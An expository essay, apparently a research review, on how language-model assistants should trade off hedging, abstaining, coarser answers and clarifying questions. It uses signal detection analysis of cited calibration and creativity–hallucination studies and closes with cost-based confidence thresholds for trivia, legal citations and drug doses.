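A hedge that makes readers equally wary of right and wrong answers is therefore never useful. If they act on half of each, a hedged answer is worth half as much as a plain one, so answering plainly is better when the plain answer's value is positive, and abstaining is better when it is negative. A useful hedge must lead readers to separate right answers from wrong ones, for instance by checking a source. The example assumes that they do this well, since h = 0.7 and m = 0.5 mean that they still act on 70% of the right hedged answers but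 only 17% of the wrong ones. A warned reader might also lose less by acting in a way that is easy to undo, which would lower m further.

If readers ignored the hedges entirely, the policy in the table would score only 57 points, far less than the 233 available without hedging.

The assistant must also reserve hedges for answers that are more likely to be wrong. In the table, 95% of plain answers are right, compared with 69% of hedged ones, so readers can use the wording to decide which answers to check. If the assistant hedged every answer, readers could not use the hedges to tell which answers were more likely to be wrong.

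### OpenAI's ranking

In the October version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) ranks the outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In the notation above, the ranking is 1 > h > 0 > −m > −L. In one example, the assistant correctly gives the widely published hash of "hello" (a string of characters computed from the word) but adds "If I remember correctly", and OpenAI counts the hedge as a minor fault.

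The ranking alone doesn't determine when to hedge. With L = 3, h = 0.2 and m = 2 fit the ranking, but the assistant should never hedge because m is greater than hL. Under OpenAI's rule of thumb, the assistant should express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect the user's behaviour, and be more explicit when a mistake could do more harm. This is closer to the condition derived above. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's summaries of these updates don't mention the ranking, though the August update added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

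### Does the wording match the chance of error?

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) studied how often five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, hedged without being asked to. The models answered 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one missing a key detail. Two raters looked for hedges such as "I think" and "might" in their answers.

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If a wrong answer is the signal and hedging is the "yes" response, d' is about 0.54, which means the models were poor at choosing which answers to hedge, and c is 0.95, which means they hedged rarely. The study reports an AUC of 0.56, whereas bell curves of equal width with this d' would give 0.65. The reported AUC is low partly because almost every answer fell into one of two categories.

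Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. With the payoffs in the example above, the average hedged answer should have been an abstention and the average unhedged one should have been hedged. The prompt's instruction to be accurate and concise may have discouraged hedging.

A model could still use hedges consistently, even if people would choose different words for the same level of confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. They generated more responses to the same question and measured a model's confidence in a sentence as the share of those responses that didn't contradict the sentence. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing a given hedge.

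The average was off by 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset, depending on the model, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across datasets, with a correlation of 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B. These correlations count the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When Liu and Cohan left it out, the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.27. These two models distinguished hedged from unhedged sentences fairly consistently, but not one hedge from another. This measure also counts a repeated misconception as high confidence.

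Models may also express less uncertainty when the stakes are higher. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user's wording was more anxious.

A developer can instead choose the wording from a separate confidence score, using the two thresholds as cut-offs. Readers then need to interpret the words as the developer intended. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches hedges to levels of confidence using a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected people's ratings of hedging expressions and built a tool that converts a model's hedges into confidence scores.

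### How readers respond

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested how hedges affect readers' decisions. In the study, 210 people saw recorded exchanges in which a person described puzzle pieces and GPT-4.1 chose which piece to place. Participants took the role of the person giving instructions, who couldn't see the board, and decided whether to accept each placement or intervene. Only about 36% of the placements were right.

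Each participant saw one of five versions of the exchanges. The first used the original messages, which often just repeated the instruction. Three versions added a precise description of the piece, and two of these also added hedges. In one hedged version, the researchers used the correct answers to put hedges on about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. In the other, a hedge appeared whenever GPT-4.1's estimates were spread widely enough over the possible pieces. The fifth version kept the original messages but showed the board. The table's d' and c values are rough estimates from the average acceptance rates, with a right placement as the signal and accepting a placement as the "yes" response.

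| Version | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 0.02 | −0.79 |
| Description | 79% | 57% | 0.61 | −0.49 |
| Description, hedges placed by researchers | 74% | 36% | 0.98 | −0.14 |
| Description, hedges based on model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Original message, board visible | 65% | 30% | 0.90 | 0.07 |

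The two hedged versions made participants about equally cautious, but participants' sensitivity was much higher when the researchers placed the hedges. The hedges based on GPT-4.1's uncertainty were close to random. 29 (69%) of the 42 placements they marked were wrong, compared with 64% of all placements.

On those 42 placements, the hedge reduced acceptance of wrong placements from 57% to 41% and of right ones from 87% to 49%. That makes b about 0.72 and a about 0.56, so the condition b < a fails. Whatever the penalty for an error, either a plain message or no placement would then be better than a hedge. These figures are only a rough guide to how people respond to poorly placed hedges, because there were few placements and the drop for wrong ones was not statistically significant.

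An assistant couldn't decide when to hedge the way the researchers did, because that requires knowing the right answers. Their results show that people can benefit from well-targeted hedges, although participants still accepted 34% of the wrong placements that carried one. The description alone reduced acceptance of wrong placements by 21 points and hardly changed acceptance of right ones. Giving readers a detail they can check may therefore be more useful than hedging when the model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right.

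The effect of a warning also depends on how much of the answer it covers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found in a large experiment that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect errors. A warning about the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Marking uncertainty about the relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less. Readers who check less because of a hedge could be more likely to act on wrong answers.

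### Giving a less specific answer

Hedging doesn't change a claim or its chance of being right. The assistant can instead make a less specific claim that is more likely to be true, such as giving the year of someone's birth rather than the exact date. *Granuscore* (2026) uses the term granularity for how coarsely or finely a text conveys information. OpenAI's Model Spec recommends round numbers or ranges for uncertain quantities. For the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age, it accepts "over 100" or "100-150" but not "127".

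Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, score a right answer by how much it narrows down the possibilities. For dates, they start from a period of 1,000 years. A right day earns 1 point, while a right year earns

log(1000)/log(365,000) = 0.54

A wrong answer loses 1 point however specific it is, and abstaining earns 0. If an assistant is 60% sure of the day and 95% sure of the year, the day is worth 0.20 points on average and the year 0.46. The year is the better answer whenever it is at least 1.3 times as likely to be right as the day. But the assistant should be at least 65% sure of a year before giving it, compared with 50% for a day, because a right year earns fewer points than a right day, but a wrong year still loses 1.

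Ellinger and Groh trained four models to choose how specific to be. For each question about a famous person's birth or death, they generated 20 answers and took the most specific date or place that at least 16 agreed on. They trained the model to give that answer, or to say "I don't know" if the answers shared too little. For dates, the average score rose by 0.18 to 0.77 points per question. Some of this gain could come from abstaining more, but in several tests the smaller models also did better than a fixed rule that made overly specific answers equally coarse, so they had learned more than just to give vaguer answers.

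### Asking a question

If the assistant is unsure what the user means, it can ask. Suppose a user wants the Giants' roster, two teams are equally likely, and the assistant knows both rosters. A guess has a 50% chance of being right. With the payoffs in the example, the best response without asking is to hedge, which is worth 0.10 points. Once the user names the team, a plain answer is worth 1 point, so asking is better than hedging if the penalty for asking is less than 0.9 points. Asking which team the user means won't help if the assistant already knows that but is unsure of the roster.

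OpenAI's Model Spec also weighs the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a clarifying question. If a user asks about the Giants, it recommends asking which team they mean unless the context makes it clear. For a question about colleges in Rochester, it recommends assuming New York and mentioning that the user may have meant another Rochester.

Models often neither ask for clarification nor state their assumptions. When Sadi and colleagues removed a key detail from their questions, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. They answered the rest and got 52.0% wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. They stated an assumption or noted that something was missing in only 5.7% of their answers to the incomplete questions. When Poelitz and colleagues showed the models pictures of the pieces in the puzzle task, GPT-4.1 asked for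 clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%.

A model that has the option to ask may not use it well. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models 50 synthetic patient cases, each at four stages with 25% to 100% of the facts revealed. At each stage, a model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. The models didn't all make the same choice at 137 of the 200 stages. Yang and Wu didn't tell the models how many facts remained. With every fact revealed, Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more in half of the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

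Yang and Wu also tested Qwen with only two options, diagnosing or abstaining. It gave 105 right diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. When it could also ask for more information, it gave about 78 right and 30 wrong, or about 27 fewer right diagnoses and only about 2 fewer wrong ones. The test's rules may explain part of the loss, since Qwen asked for more information in 25 cases where none was left, and these counted as having no diagnosis.

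Qwen's choice of question also seemed to affect how often it gave a diagnosis more than how often the diagnosis was right. It gave a diagnosis 67.6% of the time when given the fact that answered its question, and 57.1% of the time when given a randomly chosen fact. The diagnoses were right 64.8% of the time in the first case and 66.7% in the second. The comparison covered only 105 questions, so even the difference in how often Qwen gave a diagnosis is uncertain.

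## Do creativity and factuality trade off, or is it a choice of criterion?

People who want new ideas from an assistant often want the ones it is unsure of, and those are more likely to be false. Some conclude that an assistant can't be creative without hallucinating. Bown's *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong* responds to a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that hallucinations are a good thing because GPT's strength is its creativity. That remark could rest on at least three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

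The mildest form of the trade-off concerns a single model. If its confidence cut-off is lowered, it will output more new truths and more falsehoods. This changes only the criterion, so the model moves along the same ROC curve. A strict cut-off excludes a disproportionate share of new truths, because the statements in which a model has the most confidence tend to be ones repeated in its training text, and those are rarely new.

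A much stronger claim is that no model can produce more new truths without also producing more falsehoods. This would be a limit on sensitivity. If the claim were true, any change that made a model more factual would also make it less creative, even if the change improved how the model checks its own ideas.

The last claim is that fiction and brainstorming aren't assertions, so truth is the wrong signal for them. A story premise should be judged by whether it is worth developing, and a poor one wastes a few seconds of the reader's time. If this is right, the best cut-off and the evidence it applies to will change with the purpose, even if the model stays the same.

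Suppose an assistant has thought of 1,000 research ideas, and 200 of them would hold up if tested. The table shows how many it would offer under three policies.

| Policy | d' | Sound ideas offered | Unsound ideas offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cut-off | 1.5 | 88 | 40 |
| Looser cut-off | 1.5 | 149 | 160 |
| Better judgement | 2.5 | 161 | 40 |

Loosening the cut-off adds 61 sound ideas and 120 unsound ones, while raising d' to 2.5 adds 73 sound ideas and no unsound ones. The last row would be impossible if no model could improve in both creativity and factuality.

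Now suppose the 1,000 candidates are premises for short stories, a writer would want to use 200 of them, and reading a bad one subtracts a twentieth of the value that a good one adds. If the assistant's d' for good premises is also 1.5, its best criterion is ln(4 × 0.05)/1.5, or −1.07. At that criterion it offers 694 premises, of which 501 are bad. This policy scores 168 points, compared with 86 for the strict cut-off, though it would be terrible for medical facts. The d' here measures how well the assistant tells good premises from bad ones, and its ability to tell true from false may be a poor guide to that.

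These examples hold the list of candidates fixed. An assistant can also offer a larger number of sound ideas by generating more candidates. If it doubles the list with candidates of the same quality, it offers twice as many sound ideas and twice as many unsound ones, without any change in d' or c. When creativity and error rise together in an experiment, the only change may therefore be the number of attempts.

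### Is there a fixed budget?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that the tradeoff is real. They write A for a model's accuracy, C for its creativity, α for the weight on creativity and κ for the model's total capacity, and propose that

A + αC = κ

Any rise in C then lowers A by α times as much. But the paper assumes the equation rather than proving it, introducing it as a natural framework. The paper then derives the negative relation from the equation, and any two quantities with a fixed weighted sum must trade off. Even if the equation held, a better model could have a larger κ, which would allow both C and A to be higher.

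Most of the paper's evidence is about sampling. Raising the temperature makes text more varied but less accurate. This compares one model with itself, so it can't show what a better model could do.

Mohsin and colleagues also present an argument that improvisation requires hallucination. On this argument, a model that stayed within its training text would never generate anything new, so it must go beyond the text to be novel, and there it can make errors. This wrongly equates what is in the training text with what is true. An unnoticed link between two known facts is true but absent from the text, and by the paper's own figure, demonstrably false claims make up 2–3% of common web text. A model that goes beyond its training text does risk error, but how many errors it makes depends on how well it can check its new ideas.

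The paper's theorems on hallucination don't settle the matter either. One proves that no computable model can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The model in the proof must output "stops" or "doesn't stop". A model that could abstain would leave some questions unanswered, but it could avoid making false statements. The theorem also includes no measure of creativity.

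The paper concedes that a model may be uncertain about the next word either because it lacks knowledge or because many continuations are equally good, and that in the second case variety doesn't harm correctness. It adds that models can't distinguish the two cases, so sampling can't adapt to them. A method that could separate them even roughly could add variety where it is harmless and remove it where it isn't.

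### Theorems on validity and breadth

The mathematics of learning from examples provides a firmer argument. In a model that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024, a "language" is any infinite set of valid strings, such as grammatical sentences or true statements. A generator has a list of candidate languages and receives more and more examples from one of them, without any indication of which one. It must produce new strings from that language.

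Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any countable list of languages (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), a generator can produce only valid new strings after finitely many mistakes. But their method avoids mistakes by drawing on narrower and narrower sets, so it may leave out most valid strings.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, defined breadth as a generator's ability to produce every valid string it hasn't already seen. They proved that for most interesting collections of languages, a generator with breadth must sometimes produce invalid strings.

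For example, suppose the strings are integers, and either all of them are valid or only those at or above some unknown limit. The lowest example a generator has seen is −40. If it never goes below −40, it makes no mistakes, but it misses infinitely many valid numbers if there is no limit. If it does go below −40, it makes mistakes if the limit is −40. More examples don't resolve this, because any finite set of them is consistent both with no limit and with a limit at the lowest number seen.

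The general proof works by contradiction. If a generator had both validity and breadth, someone could identify the true language by checking which strings the generator can produce. But E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had already shown that for many collections of languages, no method can identify the true one from valid examples alone.

The result assumes that the generator sees only valid examples and that the collection's languages can't be identified from such examples. It also assumes that we can determine whether the generator can produce a given string. This holds for any program that generates text one token at a time, so the theorem covers language models. Breadth means producing every valid string, but a generator that eventually settles on a fixed set of outputs can't avoid invalid strings even if it is allowed to miss finitely many valid ones.

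Kalavasis and colleagues prove that validity and breadth are compatible for every countable collection if the generator also receives examples marked invalid. In the number case, the generator can operate without a limit until it receives a number marked invalid, then use the lowest valid number it has received as the limit. The researchers suggest that feedback after pretraining could supply such examples. The impossibility theorem therefore applies to learning from valid examples alone, not to every possible model.

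The result is also all-or-nothing, since a generator fails the test if it has any chance of producing one invalid string. On an ROC plot, the theorem rules out only the top left corner. It doesn't limit how close a model can get to that corner, so it allows one model to have a better curve than another.

Later work measures breadth by degree. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, describe their earlier proof that a generator can always cover at least half of a ranked list of the valid strings while producing only valid strings from some point on. The limit of half comes from the setup rather than from requiring validity. An adversary reveals one string for each string the generator produces, so it can claim about half of them first. Even a generator that knew the true language from the start could guarantee no more than half.

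Good overall coverage can still leave large gaps. Kleinberg and Wei also place strings at points in space, as language models do when they represent text as lists of numbers, and require good coverage in every sufficiently large region. The best guaranteed coverage can then be anything from zero to one half, depending on the collection and the true language. If the guarantee is zero, the generator may produce almost nothing in ever larger regions of valid strings. An assistant with this fault might be accurate and varied overall but never cover certain topics.

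If the strings lie along a line, one generator can achieve the best possible local coverage for every language in the collection. In two or more dimensions, achieving the best coverage for one possible language can mean worse coverage for another. Every generator in the comparison must eventually be valid, so the tradeoff is between breadth for different languages, not between breadth and validity. In two or more dimensions, regions with very few valid strings can also reduce the guarantee to zero even when the language is known, so some of the loss isn't due to uncertainty.

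*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows a fixed rate of invalid output. For any hallucination rate above zero and any breadth up to one half, it constructs a collection for which a generator can achieve exactly that rate and breadth. No generator for that collection can achieve greater breadth by hallucinating more, or hallucinate less by narrowing its output. Because one generator reaches both limits, hallucination and breadth don't trade off in these collections. The collections must be uncountable, since Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem guarantees valid output for countable ones.

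*Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) states its guarantees in terms of precision and recall, which brings the theory closer to the measures used for assistants. Precision is the share of the output that is valid, which equals one minus the risk on a risk-coverage curve. Recall is the share of valid strings that the generator produces, which corresponds to the hit rate.

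### Do abstaining and labelling escape the theorem?

Abstaining doesn't avoid the trade-off between validity and breadth, because a valid string that the generator withholds counts as missing. A generator that never outputs a number below −40 in effect abstains on all of those numbers. It stays valid by giving up breadth, as the theorem requires.

Labelling can avoid this trade-off. The generator could state every number from −40 upwards plainly and mark every lower number as a conjecture. It would never present an invalid number as valid, and its output would include every valid number. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only generators that either produce a string or omit it, without labels.

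But a generator could satisfy the same two conditions by labelling every unverified string, even nonsense, as a conjecture. As with hedges, labelled ideas are useful only if enough of them are true or if readers can easily sort the good from the bad. Labelling therefore removes the contradiction between breadth and honesty, but the usefulness of the conjectures still depends on the sensitivity of the model or its readers.

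### Raising the temperature

*Shakespearean Sparks* (He, Zhang and Cheng, 2025) reports the most direct evidence that creativity and hallucination rise together. The study tested four Llama models, with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, on trivia and search questions that had at least three accepted answers. Each model answered each question 50 times. The hallucination score was the share of incorrect responses. For the creativity score, a program grouped the correct responses by meaning and counted the groups.

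As the temperature rose from 0.6 to 1.0, the creativity and hallucination scores both rose. He et al. conclude that creativity always comes with hallucination, but almost any model would behave this way. For example, a model might give one right answer a probability of 70%, two other right answers 6% and 4%, and four wrong answers 5% each. The table shows the expected results of 50 attempts at each temperature.

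| Temperature | Different right answers found | Share of responses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 5% |
| 1.0 | 2.8 | 20% |

Both figures rise because the less likely right answers are about as probable as the wrong ones, so raising the temperature produces more of both. This supports the claim about a single model only loosely, since temperature changes which answers the model gives as well as how cautious it is. The result doesn't show what would happen if the model checked its 50 responses before showing them. A good checker could keep all the right answers found at the higher temperature and discard most of the wrong ones.

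The creativity score rightly does not reward errors. But it counts groups of similar responses, and many accepted answers to trivia questions are different names for the same thing, so part of the score may reflect differences in wording. It also measures how much a model's responses differ from each other, not whether any is new to the person asking.

The comparison between models gives more direct evidence on whether a better model can improve both creativity and factuality. He and colleagues found that larger models were both more creative and more prone to hallucination, with the 13-billion-parameter model the most creative. But four models are too few to establish a general limit, and these came from three generations of Llama, so they differed in training as well as size. The study also took answers from the models' intermediate layers, which people don't normally use.

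### Reducing hallucination directly

If factuality necessarily came at the expense of creativity, every method of reducing hallucination should make a model less creative. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected roughly that. They tested three methods on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with one to 70 billion parameters:

- In chain of verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check it, answers them and revises the draft.
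- DoLa, short for decoding by contrasting layers, favours words whose probability grows between an early layer of the network and the last.
- Retrieval adds relevant documents to the prompt.

The researchers tested the method on two benchmarks. In NeoCoder, the model solves 199 programming problems with more and more techniques banned, so it must find unusual solutions. In CS4, it writes stories that must satisfy up to 39 constraints. On both, they measured convergent creativity (meeting the requirements) and divergent creativity (producing something different). The table shows how divergent creativity changed relative to the same model without the method.

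| Method | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of verification | Up 2–4% for two models, by as much as 12.5% for the smallest Llama; −3% to +2% for Mistral | Up 5–8% for Llama models, about 2% for Mistral |
| DoLa | Mostly down 0.5–2.5% | Down 2–3% for two models, up to 8% for the smallest Llama |
| Retrieval | Between −5% and +3% | Not tested |

Convergent creativity changed little. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the verification questions lead the model to consider alternatives instead of settling on its first approach. They found that activity in early layers predicted divergent creativity better than activity in later layers, which may explain why DoLa reduces it. When they amplified the layers most associated with creativity and suppressed those least associated with it, divergent creativity rose and convergent creativity did not fall.

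These results are evidence against a general rule that reducing hallucination reduces creativity, but the divergent scores are a weak measure of good new ideas. On NeoCoder, the score is the share of a program's techniques that don't appear in any of about 30 human solutions to the same problem. A program that uses five techniques, two of them new, scores 0.4 whether or not it works. The story score is based on the share of short word sequences that aren't repeated, so it measures how varied the wording is and tends to be higher for shorter texts.

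A measure that ignores correctness can make a tradeoff appear where there is none, or hide a real one. If a method stopped a model from writing strange programs that don't work, the model's divergent score would fall although nothing of value had been lost, and if the method led to more of these programs, the score would rise. Neither benchmark measures factual hallucination, so the results don't show how much each method improved factuality on these tasks. The results could be more informative if the researchers counted new techniques only in programs that pass all the tests, and reported the number of failed programs too.

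### Moving the cut-off word by word

In *REAL Sampling*, Chang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two kinds of uncertainty that Mohsin and colleagues describe. They started from nucleus sampling, in which a model chooses each word at random from the most probable candidates, whose probabilities add up to at most a fixed total p. A low p removes wrong names when the model is guessing who wrote a film, but it also removes good ways of starting the next sentence.

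A model's probabilities may be equally spread out in both cases. The difference is that a larger model would be surer of the screenwriter but no surer of how the sentence should start. Chang and colleagues measured the spread with entropy, which is high when many words have similar probabilities. They then trained a small model with 70 million parameters to predict how entropy falls as language models grow, and extended the curve to a model of infinite size. Any entropy above that level, the residual entropy R, is a sign that the model is less certain than it should be. The cut-off for each word is

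p = exp(−R/T)

where T is a constant that the developer sets. With T = 1, the model can choose from all words when R is 0, from the top 61% of the probability when R is 0.5, and from the top 37% when R is 1. The paper proves that at T = 1 this removes every false candidate, provided that the estimate of R is exact and the model's relative probabilities for the true candidates are right. Neither condition holds exactly in practice. A tiny model can't know how many screenwriters each film had, but it can learn that a name usually leaves less freedom than the start of a clause.

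The main test used Pythia 6.9B, an open model, to continue 16,000 prompts. The researchers scored factuality by comparing the text with relevant Wikipedia pages, and diversity by measuring how often word sequences repeated. All 13 existing sampling methods showed a tradeoff between the two when the researchers changed their settings. REAL sampling also showed one when they changed T, but it was more factual at the same diversity and more diverse at the same factuality. When they combined it with a method that contrasts the model's predictions with another model's, the text was more factual than when the model always chose the likeliest word, and more diverse than with nucleus sampling at p = 0.5.

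This is good evidence for the claim about a single model and against a general limit. Each method has its own curve, on which more variety means more errors, but a better evidence variable moves the whole curve. Always choosing the most likely word is about as cautious as ordinary sampling can be, so moving the old cut-off can't produce text that is more factual than that and also fairly varied.

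The experiment doesn't show that the model found more new truths. Its measure of diversity counts word sequences, and REAL sampling adds variety mainly where truth isn't at stake. The experiment also checks statements against Wikipedia, so a true statement missing from the retrieved pages gets no credit. The result could reflect more varied prose around the same facts, which would be useful to a reader but isn't what a scientist looking for hypotheses needs.

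### Counting distinct ideas that are true

Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring new truths with CREATE, a benchmark of 931 questions that each call for as many connections as possible between two things. One question is how the racing driver Sebastian Vettel is connected to someone who has been Kelly Piquet's partner. One answer is that Vettel drove for Toro Rosso, as did Piquet's partner, Max Verstappen.

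Each connection, or path, gets a quality score from 1 to 5 based on its weakest link. Having the same parent is a strong link because few people share it, and having the same nationality is a weak one. The creative utility of a list of paths is

s = Σ γⁱ⁻¹ · f(uᵢ) · dᵢ

where f(uᵢ) is the quality of the i-th path, dᵢ is its distance from the most similar path already counted, and γ is the user's patience with long lists. With γ = 0.9, two completely different paths of quality 4 are worth 4 + 3.6, or 7.6, while two near-copies are worth little more than 4. A path with a false link normally scores zero.

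To study the effect of factuality, Wadhwa and colleagues varied the share of a path's links that had to be true for the path to count. Creative utility fell for every model as this cut-off rose, which they describe as a tradeoff. But the models had already written their paths, and a stricter cut-off only removed paths from the total, so utility could hardly have risen. The fall shows how much of each model's score came from false paths, but not what would happen if the model became more factual.

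The table compares models by the average number of paths per question before and after the factuality check, with false paths calculated as the difference. It also shows the creative utility of the true paths at γ = 0.9.

| Model | Paths offered | True | False | Utility of true paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 24.1 | 15.3 | 8.7 | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
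| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.1 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 12.1 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, highest effort | 11.4 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

Gemini, Sonnet and GPT-5-mini offered almost the same number of false paths, but Sonnet found about twice as many true ones as Gemini, and GPT-5-mini found even more. Opus 4.7 found more true paths than gpt-oss-120b and offered fewer false ones. These comparisons contradict the claim that more new truths must come with more falsehoods. Sonnet had the highest utility of the models in the table because its true paths were more varied than GPT-5-mini's.

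The models also differ in what they know and how long they search, so a better ability to tell true paths from false ones isn't the only possible explanation. GPT-5-mini generated about 23,000 tokens per question, Sonnet about 12,000 and Gemini fewer than 2,000. More attempts can greatly increase the number of true paths without any change in the model. When Wadhwa and colleagues combined several independent responses from GPT-4.1, the number of true paths rose from 6.0 to 18.6 while the number of tokens tripled. Utility rose only from 9.4 to 16.0, partly because many of the extra paths resembled earlier ones.

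Like most accuracy benchmarks, CREATE has no penalty for errors, so it rewards guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly partly because it tended to leave out paths that might be false, even though the prompt asked for as many as possible. It gave fewer true paths than Gemini 3 Pro (4.6 compared with 5.9), and their utility was lower (8.7 compared with 10.4), as would happen with a stricter criterion. If a true path earned a point and a false one lost a point, Gemini 3 Pro would score below zero.

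Errors by the automatic judge probably make creativity and factuality look more opposed than they are. In a check of 346 links, the judge caught 94% of the false ones but also marked 23% of the true ones as false. If its errors were independent, a path with three true links would have only a 46% chance of passing. The judge was especially error-prone on obscure people and things, so it may often have rejected true connections that few people would have thought of, which the benchmark is meant to reward.

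### When truth is the wrong signal

Bown describes creativity as a search that combines generating ideas with evaluating them. In brainstorming, participants aim for quantity and postpone judgement, because judging too early can close off promising directions. People can do this without believing everything they imagine. In signal detection terms, they use a lax criterion for suggesting an idea and a strict one for asserting it.

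Bown asked GPT-4 to complete the title of a 2004 paper beginning "Development and the". It replied "Development and the Baldwin Effect: Evolution by Any Other Name?", inventing the part after the colon. That might be a good suggestion for a new paper's title, but it is false as a citation. The wording and the model's confidence could be identical in both cases, so only the purpose determines whether it counts as an error.

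Some errors are still serious when the purpose is creative. Bown also describes a supermarket's recipe app that recommended an "aromatic water mix" which would have produced chlorine gas. For a recipe idea, the signal to detect is safety rather than truth, and missing a dangerous recipe does far more harm than rejecting a dull one.

The experiments provide little direct evidence on whether assistants make this distinction. Banerjee and colleagues' story test and a test by Chang and colleagues, in which REAL sampling didn't harm story-writing, both treat fiction as a separate task with its own measures. Neither tests whether a model treats the same idea differently when offering it as a suggestion than when stating it as a fact. In CREATE, adding an instruction to be creative raised GPT-5-mini's utility only from 8.54 to 8.56 and GPT-4.1's only from 9.4 to 9.9. But that instruction asked for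 different kinds of connection without changing the penalty for being wrong, so it doesn't show whether a change of purpose would move the criterion.

### An experiment that would separate the claims

A test of all three claims needs a fixed set of candidate ideas, so that differences in the number of ideas are not confused with differences in judgement. Programming problems or mathematical conjectures with known answers would be suitable, because a computer can check whether a solution works. Researchers would use several models to generate candidates at a range of temperatures, then pool the candidates, remove duplicates, and label each one valid or invalid and new or familiar. NeoCoder's problems already come with tests and human solutions that would supply both labels.

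Each model would then estimate the probability that each candidate in the pool is valid. Varying the cut-off for accepting candidates would show how many new valid ideas the model accepts for each number of invalid ones. If its estimates are informative, both numbers will rise as the cut-off becomes looser, as the claim about a single model predicts. Giving the same model a better checker, such as the ability to run some tests, would show whether sensitivity can improve. If there were a limit that no model could pass, extra checking would bring no more new valid ideas at the same number of invalid ones, so a single clear improvement would refute such a limit. Failing to find an improvement wouldn't prove that the limit exists.

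The models would also judge the same candidates under different instructions. In one condition, they would choose which ideas to present as established results, gaining 1 point for each valid idea and losing 3 for each invalid one. In another, they would choose which ideas to suggest for someone else to test, with the same gain but a loss of only 0.25. If 20% of the candidates are valid and the model's d' is 1.5, its best criterion is 1.66 for established results and 0 for suggestions. A model that treats the two purposes alike will use the same criterion for both.

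For fiction, the researchers would need a new label as well as a new penalty. Writers could rate the candidates as premises for a story about an inventor, without being told which ones work. If truth is the wrong signal for fiction, a model's estimate of whether each candidate is valid should predict the writers' ratings poorly, and a model asked to pick premises should rank the candidates differently from one asked to pick working solutions.

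## How should thresholds be set when errors cost different amounts in different domains?

The formula for the best confidence threshold needs costs, and outside a benchmark nobody supplies them. A developer has to estimate them for each use, then check that the assistant's confidence means what the formula assumes. One workable procedure has six steps:

1. List the possible outcomes: a right answer, a wrong answer, an abstention, and anything else the assistant can do, such as passing the question to a person.
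2. Estimate what each outcome costs the people it affects, including the cost of getting no answer.
3. Collect questions from the domain with known answers, and measure how often the assistant is right at each level of confidence.
4. Choose the threshold, either from the formula or by trying several on those questions and keeping the cheapest.
5. Test that threshold once, on questions that played no part in choosing it.
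6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of question changes.

### Costs for three cases

The threshold in step 2 depends only on the cost ratio r from the earlier derivation, which is the loss from a wrong answer instead of no answer, divided by the gain from a right one. The threshold is r/(1 + r).

Someone who asks a trivia question might save a minute of searching if the answer is right and waste a minute if it is wrong. The ratio is then 1 and the threshold is 50%.

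A lawyer who asks for a case to cite might save 20 minutes if the citation is right. If the case is wrong or doesn't exist, the lawyer might lose three hours on average, counting the time to repair the mistake and the small chance of filing it with a court. The loss is nine times the gain, so the threshold for giving a citation is 90%.

A nurse who asks the assistant for a drug dose might save five minutes of looking it up in a reference book. Suppose that one in 50 wrong doses gets past the pharmacist and reaches a patient, and that the hospital would spend 200 hours of staff time to prevent the harm from each one that does. On average, a wrong answer is then as bad as losing four hours of staff time, which is 48 times what a right answer saves, so the threshold for answering is 98% confidence.

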